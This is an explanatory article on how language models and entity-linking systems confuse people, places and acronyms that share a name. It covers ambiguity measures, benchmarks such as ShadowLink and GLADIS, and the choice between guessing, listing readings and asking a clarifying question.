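# Entity conflation in language models and when to ask which one the user means

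## Shared names and the ways an answer can go wrong

Entity conflation is an error in which a language model presents facts about two or more things as facts about one, usually because they share a name. A closely related error is to answer about the wrong person or thing with that name without mentioning that there are others. Even a plain question like "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" can lead to either error. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) uses this example to introduce a collection of test questions about shared names.

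A language model is a program that builds its reply one piece of text at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing to compute which piece is likely to come next. Many products add retrieval, which searches for documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Developers usually also train the model with a reward, a score for each reply, so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

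Nothing in the Jordan question shows which person the user means. Most people who type it probably mean the basketball player, who took a degree in geography at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Someone reading a machine-learning textbook may mean Michael I. Jordan, the Berkeley researcher, who studied psychology at Louisiana State, mathematics at Arizona State and cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego. More than a dozen other people with the same or nearly the same name have encyclopedia articles, including an English goalkeeper, an Irish politician and a mycologist.

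An entity is a particular thing in the world that can have a name, such as a person, company, place or product. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity, here the words "Michael Jordan". The athlete and the researcher are namesakes, which are different entities with the same name. The candidates are all the entities that the mention could refer to.

### The possible replies

| Reply | What it might look like for this question |
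|---|---|
| Silent guess | He studied geography at the University of North Carolina. |
| Conflated answer | He has a geography degree from North Carolina and a doctorate in cognitive science from San Diego. |
| Stated assumption | Assuming you mean the basketball player, he went to the University of North Carolina. |
| List covering each bearer | The basketball player went to North Carolina; the machine-learning researcher went to Louisiana State, Arizona State and San Diego; and so on. |
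| Clarifying question | Do you mean the basketball player or the machine-learning researcher? |
| Refusal | I can't answer without knowing which Michael Jordan you mean. |

Real replies mix these. A model can answer about the athlete and then ask whether the user meant someone else. A list of every Michael Jordan would fill a page, so in practice a list includes only the best-known few.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) labels each reply as a direct answer, a clarifying question or a refusal, and allows more than one label per reply. These labels are enough to establish its finding that models rarely ask clarifying questions. But the scheme counts a silent guess, a stated assumption, a full list and a conflated answer all as direct answers, even though they affect the user very differently.

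*Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three policies a developer can choose for handling an unclear question: rewrite it into a clear one before answering, answer every reading of it, or ask the user. A system that rewrites might turn "Michael Jordan" into "Michael Jordan, the basketball player", and unless the product displays the new wording, the user can't see that the system guessed. The survey accordingly rates rewriting as high-risk when the system gets it wrong, answering every reading as low-risk, and asking as free of risk. The last rating is generous, since a question still takes up one of the user's turns and can offer the wrong choices.

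### A wrong person, a composite person, a made-up fact

If a model guesses which Michael Jordan a user means without saying so, it may well be right, and a user who meant the basketball player loses nothing. But a user who meant the researcher gets a fluent reply that is accurate about the wrong person and doesn't mention that there is another Michael Jordan. Unless that user already knows the answer, little in the text would make them suspicious.

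A conflated answer combines facts about different people, so it describes no real person. In the conflated answer in the table, both degrees are real, and the sentence reads like an ordinary if slightly unusual career. Only the dates would reveal the error, because the doctorate dates from 1985 and the geography degree from 1986. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, made this kind of error when Lee and colleagues asked it when "Senator Grundy" sat in the United States Senate. It gave a single senator two periods in office a hundred years apart, combining Felix Grundy (1829 to 1838) with Joseph R. Grundy (1929 to 1930).

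The worry is older than language models of this kind. Bunescu and Paşca, in *Using Encyclopedic Knowledge for Named Entity Disambiguation*, raised it about programs that collect facts from many web pages. Such a program might combine a page about John Williams the film composer with one about a John Williams who won the Victoria Cross at the battle of Rorke's Drift, and infer that the composer fought there.

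Pure invention is a separate fault. If a model credits Michael Jordan with a degree that no Michael Jordan ever took, a search for the claim should find no support. A search for either half of the conflated answer, however, finds good sources. A fact-checker who verifies a reply piece by piece can therefore catch the invention and still miss the conflation, unless they also check whom each source is about. The silent guess is even harder to catch this way, because every piece is true and concerns the same man. It is an error only if the user meant someone else, which the checker may be unable to find out.

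### Ambiguity, variability and a way to measure them

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses "mention ambiguity" for one name with several possible entities, as when "Obama" could be Barack or Michelle, and "mention variability" for one entity with several names, as with the rugby team that appears as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". Michael Jordan, the basketball player, is another example of variability, since he is also called MJ and Air Jordan.

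The typical mistakes are merging two people into one because of ambiguity and splitting one thing into two because of variability, for instance by filing "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names of the same basketball team, as separate clubs. Ambiguity and variability also interact, since people shorten names once the context seems clear, and a shorter name could usually refer to more things. "Jordan" on its own could also be a country or a river.

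Sakata and colleagues measure the variability of an entity's names by taking every pair, counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging the results. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one edit over five characters, which gives 0.2. Names with almost nothing in common score close to 1.

For ambiguity they use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

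H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a name's uses that refer to candidate i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits. Each candidate contributes pᵢ multiplied by −log₂ pᵢ, and this second factor is small when the name often refers to that candidate and large when it rarely does.

If a name refers to one person 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, its entropy is about 0.47 bits. The common bearer contributes 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.137, and the rare one contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.332. If the two people split the uses evenly, each contributes 0.5 × 1 and the total is 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A name with a single bearer has an entropy of zero.

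In the corpus that Sakata and colleagues used, "Ohio" referred to the state 198 times and to the Ohio River 12 times, an entropy of about 0.32 bits. "Oxford" referred to the English city 26 times, to the university 13 times, and 6 times each to a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency. Its entropy is about 1.72 bits, not far below the 2 bits that four equally common candidates would produce.

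The failure rate of a silent guess depends only on the largest share of a name's uses. Entropy, which is easily misread as this failure rate, measures how much information it would take to pin the entity down. For example, the main bearer of a name might have 90% of the uses and one other person the remaining 10%. If ten obscure people split that 10% equally instead, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.80 bits, but guessing the main bearer still fails one time in ten.

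The shares also depend on the text they are counted from. Counts from encyclopedia text may not match what users type into an assistant, and neither will match what students type in the week of a machine-learning exam. The formula describes a name without its context, and adding "the Berkeley professor" to "Michael Jordan" removes nearly all the uncertainty.

Ambiguous names make up a small share of all names but a larger share of running text. After Sakata and colleagues dropped entities that occurred fewer than five times, 602 of the 24,289 names in their corpus (about 2.5%) had more than one candidate entity. Those 602 names accounted for 30,082 of the corpus's 164,516 sentences (about 18%). Dropping rare entities presumably hid many rare namesakes, so the real figures are likely higher.

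### Why the test names come from Wikipedia

Testing a program on shared names requires a set of such names and a record of what each one can refer to. Wikipedia's volunteers had already compiled both to help readers find the right article. Under Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline, editors must help readers reach the article they want whenever a word or phrase might lead to more than one existing article. The disambiguation page "Mercury", for example, lists links to the element, the planet and the Roman god, among others.

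Some names have what editors call a primary topic. Judged by usage, this is the topic readers are much more likely to want than any other, and more likely to want than all the others combined. Its article takes the plain name, and a line at the top (a "hatnote") links to the other topics with that name or to a list of them. Editors can also consider lasting importance, which sometimes conflicts with usage, as with Apple the company and the fruit. They are supposed to disregard which meaning comes to their own mind first. For example, an American may think of Alabama on reading "Birmingham", but the article with that title is about the English city.

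This amounts to a detailed policy for answering ambiguous queries. A disambiguation page works like a clarifying question, and an article with a hatnote works like an answer with a stated assumption. Where editors follow the guideline, nothing on the site is equivalent to a silent guess.

Bunescu and Paşca saw early that software could use Wikipedia to tell apart entities that share a name. The May 2005 English edition they used listed 22 entities under "John Williams". It also had redirect pages for entities with several names, so that "USA", "Estados Unidos" and even the misspelling "Untied States" all lead to the article on the United States. Links inside articles were also useful, because an editor who links the words "John Williams" to the composer's page has in effect labelled that mention with its correct entity. Bunescu and Paşca extracted 1,783,868 such labelled examples of ambiguous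 names.

Disambiguation pages are also useful to people who build question-answering tests, including Lee and colleagues. Each entry leads to an article full of facts, so one page gives them a shared name, a set of candidates, and a source for the correct answer about each, without paying anyone to come up with pairs of namesakes.

Disambiguation pages leave out everyone without a Wikipedia article. Bunescu and Paşca allowed for this by adding an extra candidate that stood for any entity outside Wikipedia, and their program chose it when no listed bearer of the name scored well enough. A user who asks an assistant to email John Williams most likely means none of the 22 people listed. Tests drawn from these pages therefore measure confusion among more or less famous people, and a good score is weak evidence that a model can tell apart colleagues, patients or customers who share a name.

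### Other kinds of missing information

A question can be unclear even when everyone agrees on the entity. "When did Michael Jordan retire?" has three defensible answers for the basketball player, because he retired three times. Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions into six types and put the rest in a seventh category.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which of several entities with the same name | Who is Ben Stone? |
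| Temporal | The year, date or season | Who was the president? |
| Version | Which edition, release or remake of a work | Who played Annie? |
| Scope | The level of detail, such as a whole war or one battle | Where did fighting happen in WWI? |
| Locale | The country or region | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? |
| Semantic | The meaning of the wording itself | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? |

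Namesake ambiguity, the identity row, differs from the other rows in the effect of a wrong guess. A model that assumes the wrong year usually still gives a fact about the right thing, and the user may notice that it looks out of date. If the model assumes the wrong Michael Jordan, it has the wrong subject, and everything it adds about his career or family will also be wrong for that user.

Some cases fit more than one row. The Annie films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 are versions of one story, but they have different casts, and a film database would list each as a separate entity. Under Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline, editors should write a single general article on supreme courts rather than a disambiguation page, because the courts of different countries are instances of one kind of thing. But a user who asks what "the Supreme Court" decided last week needs an answer about one particular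 court.

Models draw the boundaries between types of ambiguity differently from people. For questions that a model had correctly judged ambiguous, Su and Cardie used another model, GPT-5, to sort the explanations by type. The models' explanations cited identity more often than human explanations did and scope far less often, with GPT-4 differing the most. Some of that gap may come from the blurry boundaries between types rather than from misunderstanding. Still, the gap means that a model's report of a shared name is not good evidence that two entities share it.

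Published taxonomies label ambiguities differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Tanjim and colleagues reduce several earlier schemes to three broad classes: syntactic, where a sentence has more than one grammatical structure; semantic, where a word or phrase has more than one meaning; and contextual, where the setting is missing. Their semantic class includes namesakes, but Su and Cardie use "semantic" only for wording and classify namesakes separately. An unstated year is "contextual" in the first scheme and "temporal" in the second. A reported rate of "semantic ambiguity" could therefore include every Michael Jordan question in a test or none of them, depending on the scheme.

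## How entity linking matches a name to the right entry

Entity linking is the task of matching a mention of an entity to the right entry in a knowledge base, an organised collection of entries such as Wikipedia or a company's product catalogue. A language model can answer a question about Michael Jordan without running a separate linker, but its answer still has to be about a particular person with that name. Entity linking tests directly measure whether a system picks the right entity, because each test item has one correct entry.

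### The four steps

In the sentence "Michael Jordan's lecture on statistics ran long," a linker first finds the mention, "Michael Jordan". Many researchers mark the mentions in advance so their results depend only on the choice of entry.

The linker then generates candidates. Wikipedia has millions of articles, too many to compare closely with every mention, so a quick search produces a shortlist of perhaps 10 to 100. The search may look the name up in a dictionary of known names, match keywords, or compare numerical encodings of the texts. If it misses the right entry, no later step can recover it.

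Ranking the candidates combines two kinds of evidence. The popularity prior is how likely each candidate is before the linker reads any context, and a common estimate is the number of links that point to the candidate's article. The fit is how well the candidate suits the surrounding words. In probability terms:

P(candidate | context) ∝ P(candidate) × P(context | candidate)

The linker multiplies each candidate's prior by its fit, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

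Finally, a linker must be able to return "none of these", as Bunescu and Paşca's program could when Wikipedia had no entry for the person. That result is also correct when an entry exists but the search missed it.

The table below shows the example with made-up numbers. Only the ratios between the fits matter. A fit of 60 means the sentence is 60 times as likely to be written about that candidate as about one with a fit of 1.

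| Candidate | Prior | Fit with "lecture on statistics" | Result | Fit with "lecture" only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player | 0.85 | 1 | 14% | 2 | 69% |
| Researcher | 0.08 | 60 | 82% | 8 | 26% |
| Goalkeeper | 0.02 | 1 | under 1% | 1 | 1% |
| None of these | 0.05 | 4 | 3% | 2 | 4% |

The player's prior is more than ten times the researcher's. But the full sentence fits the researcher 60 times better, so he scores 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 and the player scores 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. If the writer leaves out "on statistics", the sentence fits the researcher only four times better, and the player scores higher, 1.7 to 0.64.

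If the writer meant the researcher, the linker is wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. A linker that outputs only its top entry also gives no sign that this entry had a 31% chance of being wrong.

### BLINK and GENRE

Earlier linkers depended heavily on tables of names and counts of Wikipedia links. *Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval* (Wu, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) introduced BLINK, which uses only a short description of each entity. BLINK has two copies of BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). One copy encodes the mention with the words around it, and the other encodes an entry's title and the opening sentences of its article. BLINK scores each candidate by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

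An entry's vector doesn't depend on the mention, so BLINK can compute the vectors for all entries once and store them. It can then search 5.9 million entries in about two milliseconds. But compressing a whole description into one vector loses detail, so BLINK takes up to 100 of the best candidates and runs each through another BERT model that processes the mention and the description together. On a standard set of news and web texts, the stored vectors alone gave 92.9% accuracy, and adding the second model raised it to 94.5%.

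Wu and colleagues assumed that every mention had a valid entry and left mentions without one to future work. *Reveal the Unknown* (2023) addressed these with BLINKout, which puts a special "none" entry last on the candidate list and trains the ranker to recognise when it applies.

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) describes GENRE, a system that reads the text and, instead of comparing vectors, generates the title of the right entry one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This works because every Wikipedia title is unique, and namesakes usually have a label in brackets, as in "Abe Lincoln (musician)". An entry's score is the product of the probabilities of its title's tokens, each computed from the text and the tokens before it.

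Such a model can write titles that don't exist. GENRE prevents this by storing all the valid titles, about six million, in a tree and allowing only tokens that continue one of them. Averaged over six test sets, GENRE scored 85.1 with this restriction and 79.6 without it. These scores and most of those below are F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of mentions it links correctly. If a system links every mention, F1 is the percentage it gets right. With a ready-made shortlist of candidates, GENRE scored 88.8, compared with 88.0 for the best earlier system.

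GENRE also needs much less memory than a store of vectors, and adding a new entity requires only a title, but a title gives little information about its subject. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found that GENRE and its multilingual version favoured popular entities more strongly than a rival linker called ELD did on historical texts about music.

### LELA

BLINK and GENRE both learn from millions of labelled mentions, mostly from Wikipedia. A company that wants to link mentions of its own chemical products has no such labels. In *LELA*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) proposed a method for this situation that uses general language models without training them on the linking task.

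LELA starts with an ordinary search for candidates. A small language model then judges separately whether each candidate matches the marked mention. The candidate's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The ten highest-scoring candidates go to a larger model, which sees all ten descriptions at once, along with an optional "None of the candidates". This model reasons in writing, then returns the number of its choice. LELA runs this last step ten times and takes a majority vote.

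| Test | BLINK | GENRE | LELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan wikis, such as Lego and Star Trek (older systems trained on other material) | 74.3 | 47.1 | 83.1 |
| Job skills matched to an official European list (older systems trained on Wikipedia) | 23.3 | 6.9 | 26.2 to 26.8 |
| Nine Wikipedia-based test sets (older systems trained on matching data) | 68.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 |

LELA's advantage is thus largest on unfamiliar subjects, and it disappears where the older systems have plenty of matching training data. LELA also did well on acronyms. The BLINK figure in the last row comes from the vector comparison without the closer reading.

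The fan-wiki scores count only the 68% of mentions whose right entry was on the shortlist. Over all the mentions, LELA's accuracy would be nearer 57%. On job skills, 813 of the 1,824 mentions had no counterpart in the official list, so a program that always answered "none" would score 44.6%, more than any version of LELA scored. LELA spotted only 5% to 7% of these 813 mentions with its default model, and up to 39% with another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

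Haffoudhi and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the final model, accuracy on the fan wikis fell from 83.1% to 27.2%. When they kept Qwen3-30B-A3B as the final model but stopped it from reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.2%. So most of the gain comes from comparing candidates side by side and reasoning about the context. The default version was slow, taking about 44 seconds per mention on this test. A linker trained on labelled examples needed more than 400 of them from the Star Trek wiki to match the method's accuracy.

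### Tests that defeat the popularity prior

A linker can do well on ordinary text without using the context. In the Wikipedia-based tests that Haffoudhi and colleagues used, always picking the most frequent candidate gives the right entry for 83% of mentions in a set of Reddit posts. In 2021, three groups of researchers published test sets in which this shortcut fails.

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced AmbER sets, which are groups of questions about different entities that share a name. For example, "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" is about the president, and "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about a trombonist. A system that finds the president's article for the battle question may be picking the most popular Lincoln every time, so it must also find the trombonist's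 article for the instrument question to show that it can tell the two men apart.

Every search system that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on the less popular bearers of a shared name. On questions about people, BLINK ranked the right article first for 40.5% of questions about the best-known bearer and 24.6% of questions about the others. It ranked a namesake's article above the right one for 4.4% of questions about the best-known bearer and 27.6% of questions about the others. BLINK has no explicit popularity count, so the bias must have come from something else, perhaps its training text. Simple keyword matching showed the same bias, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because famous people have longer articles. Once a question-answering model had the right article, the difference between famous and obscure bearers was mostly small.

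*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2021) presents ShadowLink, which tests linkers on short snippets from web pages. For each of 904 ambiguous names, the "Top" items are about the most popular bearer and the "Shadow" items are about a less popular one. Provatorova and colleagues call the popular bearer's effect on the less popular one "entity overshadowing", and researchers use a similar term for errors inside language models. A third group, "Tail", has rare entities whose names are mostly unambiguous.

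None of the eight linkers tested scored above 0.35 on Shadow items, where a rare entity shares its name with a more popular one. GENRE scored 0.26 on these, 0.42 on Top items, where the more popular entity is the right answer, and 0.93 on Tail items, where the entity is rare but its name is unambiguous. Rarity is therefore not much of an obstacle unless the entity also shares its name with something popular.

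Provatorova and colleagues also put each name into sentences that give no clue to what it refers to, such as "reminded me of" followed by the name. A linker's answers to these sentences show its prior. For 51% of the Shadow items, the linker REL gave the same wrong answer with the real context as with the uninformative sentences, so the real context had made no difference. For GENRE, the figure was 44%. The linker WAT had lower confidence on the uninformative sentences, which a developer could use to detect when the context gives too little information. The confidence scores of REL and GENRE did not help with this.

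Popularity affects the search for candidates as well as the ranking. When *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) tested a new ranking method on ShadowLink, it excluded items whose shortlist lacked the right entry, which left 614 Top items but only 491 Shadow items.

*Namesakes* (Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues, 2021) adds people and places that the knowledge base doesn't cover. The dataset contains 58,862 mentions of 4,148 entities and their namesakes. Annotators checked the mentions from news and from the entities' own articles by hand. Of 1,000 mentions in news stories, 724 referred to something outside the dataset's entries, and a linker without a "none" option would get all 724 wrong. The 72% rate is not typical of news, because Vasilyev and colleagues picked these stories by searching for highly ambiguous names.

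### Where current models stand

Linkers had become far better at Shadow items by August 2026. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave language models a shortlist of 16 candidates and asked them to choose one or answer "None of the candidates".

| System | Shadow | Top |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent candidate | 14.9 | 41.3 |
| Best 2021 result on Shadow items (Provatorova and colleagues) | 35 | 56 |
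| LELA (Haffoudhi and colleagues) | 48.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with a trained search (Polat and colleagues) | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with keyword search (Polat and colleagues) | 74.8 | 86.8 |
| People (Provatorova and colleagues) | 96 | 95 |

The human scores come from an easier version of the task. Two annotators chose between just two entries, and the scores leave out snippets that either of them found undecidable.

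Much of the improvement from LELA to the later study's 84.0 comes from better search. LELA's shortlists contained the right entry for only 56.7% of Shadow items, while the later study's trained search found it for 95.4%. When the right entry was on the shortlist, the two methods chose it at similar rates, about 86% for LELA and 88% for Qwen3-32B in the later study.

The prior causes some of the remaining errors. In several news reports that clearly described a sports match, GPT-5.4-mini linked "England" to the country, although the national football team was on the list. Models also often choose an entry when the right one is missing. With keyword search, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered "none" in 45% of such cases, and the best model did so in 56%. These were small and mid-sized models, and the strongest current ones may do better.

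### Identical names in the Mongol world

In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how well models can identify people from names alone and with other evidence. Their benchmark has models classify pairs of names from historical sources on the Mongol world as referring to the "same" person or "different" people, or as "ambiguous". For 108 pairs, they tested the models twice, once with only the names and once with short descriptions based on the sources, including details such as dates, family, office and place.

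| Model | Right, names only | Abstained, names only | Right, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 64.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 79.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 0% | 88.0% |

Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, such as two women both called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, all five models scored 0 out of 5 on these pairs, because comparing names can't distinguish people whose names are identical. The scoring also counts "ambiguous" as wrong, because historians know the answer.

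The models therefore scored zero in very different ways. Luna, Sol and Gemini gave no wrong answers on any of the 108 pairs, so they must have abstained on all five, which is the sensible response when given only two identical names. Terra gave only three wrong answers in total, so it abstained on at least two of the five. Qwen3-8B never abstained, so it judged all five pairs to be the same person. With the descriptions, the models got 24 of the 25 decisions right, and Sol abstained on the other.

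Qwen3-8B's remaining errors are the clearest sign that a shared or similar name can itself cause conflation. Its accuracy was 88.0% when Chen and Zhang gave it both names and descriptions, and 94.4% when they removed the names. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but all 13 errors it made with the names included merged two different people, and it judged ten of those pairs correctly from the descriptions alone.

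Chen and Zhang included only pairs for which they could find good sources on both sides, and wrote compact descriptions of what those sources say. Real archives are patchier, and someone typing a question into an assistant may supply no description at all. The near-perfect scores with evidence therefore don't mean that models have solved the problem.

### When the text doesn't settle it

Standard entity linking assumes that the text gives enough information to identify the right entry. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues required this of their questions, and gave "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" as one that fails because it applies to every Abe Lincoln. In a sample of 91 ShadowLink snippets, at least one annotator marked 14 as having too little context to identify the entity. If the sample is representative, a careful reader could not be sure of the answer for about 15% of the items given to linkers.

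The "none" option means that the right entry is missing from the list, so it doesn't cover these cases. Polat and colleagues saw GPT-5.4-mini use it for something closer to doubt. Given the mention "CHINA" and 16 plausible entries, none of which clearly matched the document, the model returned "None of the candidates". The researchers' scoring counts that answer as an error if the right entry is on the list. Chen and Zhang's "ambiguous" option expresses doubt, but in their main test it scores no higher than a wrong answer. None of these tests lets a system ask the writer which person they meant.

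## Acronyms with several meanings

Acronyms are harder than names to match to the right meaning, because a few letters replace a whole phrase. In a hospital note, "MR" can mean the title "mister", mitral regurgitation (a heart valve that lets blood leak backwards) or modified release (a drug made to dissolve slowly). One line in capitals could plausibly use all three: "MR TAN, MODERATE MR, GLICLAZIDE MR 60 MG". The phrase an acronym stands for is called its long form, and the possible long forms are called the candidates.

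There are only 676 two-letter combinations and 17,576 three-letter ones, so unrelated fields inevitably reuse them. "MR" means magnetic resonance to a radiologist but may mean mixed reality to a games developer. *GLADIS* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2023), a large test of acronym disambiguation, includes a dictionary of 1.5 million acronyms with 6.4 million long forms, 2,243 of them for "AI".

Many abbreviations never appear in a public dictionary. In *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, a review of 19 studies of abbreviations in clinical notes, Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that clinicians coin many on the spot, that some are used only within one institution, and that the same letters can mean different things in different specialties. Scientists normally spell out an acronym at first use, but clinicians rarely do because they are short of time. A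 language model trained mostly on public text may therefore not have learned what an abbreviation means on a particular ward.

### "MR" in Malaysian discharge summaries

In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* (Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2025), eleven medical graduates marked the abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries and wrote down what each one meant. Abbreviations made up about 14% of the words, and 22.6% of those abbreviations were ambiguous. The last column below shows the error rate from always picking the most common meaning.

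| Abbreviation | Meanings and number of uses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Modified release 132, mitral regurgitation 84, mister 31 | 47% |
| PR | Pulse rate 314, per rectal 20, pulmonary regurgitation 6 | 8% |
| CBG | Capillary blood glucose 197, capillary blood gas 5 | 2% |
| MG | Milligram 1,069, magnesium 9 | 0.8% |

The entropy of MR is about 1.39 bits, not far below the 1.58 bits of an acronym with three equally common meanings. Most of these summaries came from cardiology, where leaking heart valves are common, so the share of each meaning would be different in another department.

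The words around MR usually show which meaning is intended. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the abbreviation and its neighbouring words, using word vectors built from 29,895 local summaries. Its F1 was 0.987 on MR but only 0.64 on PR, probably because the rarest meaning of PR had just six examples. The team also generated synthetic examples of the rarer meanings, and if they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, the scores are too high.

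Scores from clinical studies may also overstate how well the methods work because researchers often limit the kinds of short form they process. They did so in 12 of the 19 studies that Kugic and colleagues reviewed. Some left out most or all single letters, such as "N", which can mean "nerve" or "neoplasm".

Misreading an abbreviation can have serious consequences. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Koh, Lau and Yusof, which found that 13% to 17% of physicians in one department of a Malaysian hospital had experienced delays in medication, procedures or diagnosis because of abbreviations. It also found that 9% to 12% had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments after misinterpreting one. These are shares of physicians, so they don't measure how often an abbreviation causes an error or how many patients came to harm.

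### How researchers built SciAD and GLADIS

In *What Does This Acronym Mean?*, Pouran Ben Veyseh, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2020) built SciAD, a collection of sentences from scientific papers, more cheaply than by reading and labelling tens of thousands of acronyms by hand. A program searched 6,786 papers and picked 17,506 sentences that seemed likely to contain an acronym next to its long form. Three paid workers marked the acronyms and long forms in each sentence. The team then merged spelling variants and dropped acronyms with only one meaning, and a graduate student checked the resulting dictionary. The dictionary has 732 ambiguous acronyms, with an average of 3.1 long forms each.

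To get more sentences, they assumed that an acronym keeps one meaning throughout a paper. If a paper spells out "SDP" once as "shortest dependency path", every other "SDP" in that paper gets the same label. This produced 62,441 labelled sentences. The assumption is reasonable for scientific papers, but the line about Mr Tan shows how a clinical note could violate it.

People scored an F1 of 96.1 on SciAD, compared with 81.9 for the best model of 2020 and 57.3 for always choosing the most frequent long form. In a sentence about "the optimal splitting node of RF in our regression model", RF meant "random forest", a method built from branching decision trees, but the 2020 model chose "regression functions", probably because of the word "regression".

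GLADIS is harder mainly because it has many more candidate meanings, about 200 per acronym. Its dictionary comes from the Pile (a large collection of text), the database Wikidata and a medical vocabulary. Its test sentences come from three older collections, and the scientific ones are from SciAD. Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek also built AcroBERT, a version of BERT trained on 160 million sentences containing acronyms.

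### Scores on GLADIS

In January 2026, Haffoudhi and colleagues compared AcroBERT with LELA, their method, in which a general language model reasons about a shortlist of ten candidates. The scores are percentages of correct answers. "Fine-tuned" means AcroBERT was trained further on examples from the benchmark.

| Method | General | Scientific | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 25.8 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
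| Always the most popular long form | 53.2 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| GENRE | 63.9 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| AcroBERT | 72.0 | 27.4 | 61.4 |
| AcroBERT, fine-tuned | 76.1 | 27.6 | 69.2 |
| LELA | 78.9 | 46.9 | 61.0 |

The popularity score for general text may be a copying error, since the original *GLADIS* paper has 43.2.

GENRE does fairly well on general text but fails almost completely on biomedical and scientific text, which is consistent with its being trained to generate Wikipedia titles. Fine-tuning added 7.8 points to AcroBERT's biomedical score and almost nothing to its scientific one. LELA's largest lead is on scientific text, where it beats fine-tuned AcroBERT by 19.3 points. On biomedical text, LELA trails by 8.2 points and is only 7 points better than always choosing the most popular long form.

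Newer models have narrowed the biomedical gap but not closed it. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, November 2026) reports 65.7% for LELA with a 26-billion-parameter Google Gemma 4 model. Fine-tuned AcroBERT, a much smaller model from 2023, still scores higher. Among the general models, accuracy rose sharply with size. Without extra training, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 10.7%, 20.1% and 53.5%, so even the largest of the three did no better than the popularity rule. The paper covers only open-weight models on these acronyms, and the leading commercial models may well do better.

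### Why scientific text is harder

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. AcroBERT chose the correct long form 72.0% of the time on SciAD with a shorter candidate list, according to the scores published with the *GLADIS* code. Its accuracy was 27.4% on the scientific part of GLADIS, where it had to choose among far more long forms.

The candidates also resemble one another. Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues found that 32% of SciAD sentences share a word with the acronym's long forms, compared with 1% in a similar collection from Wikipedia. They attribute this partly to longer sentences and partly to scientific long forms being close in meaning. A shared word normally helps identify the right candidate, but in the RF sentence it pointed to the wrong one. The three meanings of MR are much easier to tell apart because a person's title, a heart condition and a type of tablet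 appear among very different words.

Choosing the most common long form also works less well on scientific text, where it scores 12.3%. The right answer is a less common long form in 68.7% of the scientific items and 29.8% of the general ones, and Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek assume that this explains the low score. It can't be the full explanation, because the rule would score about 31% if the most common long form were right for all the remaining scientific items.

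Most of LELA's drop in accuracy from general to scientific text comes from its shortlists, before the final model chooses a long form. The shortlist included the right long form for 90.5% of general items but only 63.2% of scientific ones. When it did include the right one, the final model chose it 74.1% of the time on scientific items, while the general scores imply a rate of about 87%. If the scientific shortlists had been as complete as the general ones and the 74.1% rate had held, LELA would have scored about 67% on scientific text instead of 46.9%. That estimate is probably a little high, since items whose right long form was missing from the shortlist are likely to be harder than average.

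### Acronyms on the French railways

Technical documents inside a company use private vocabulary, and very few labelled examples are available. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this problem set by SNCF, the French national railway. In SNCF documents, "EP" can mean a private siding (*embranchement particulier*), a rainwater drain, a public inquiry or a career interview, among other things. Each item contained a short text and 2 to 13 possible long forms. There were 492 training items and 519 test items, and 95 acronyms in the test set did not appear in the training set. In 13.8% of the training items, none of the options was right.

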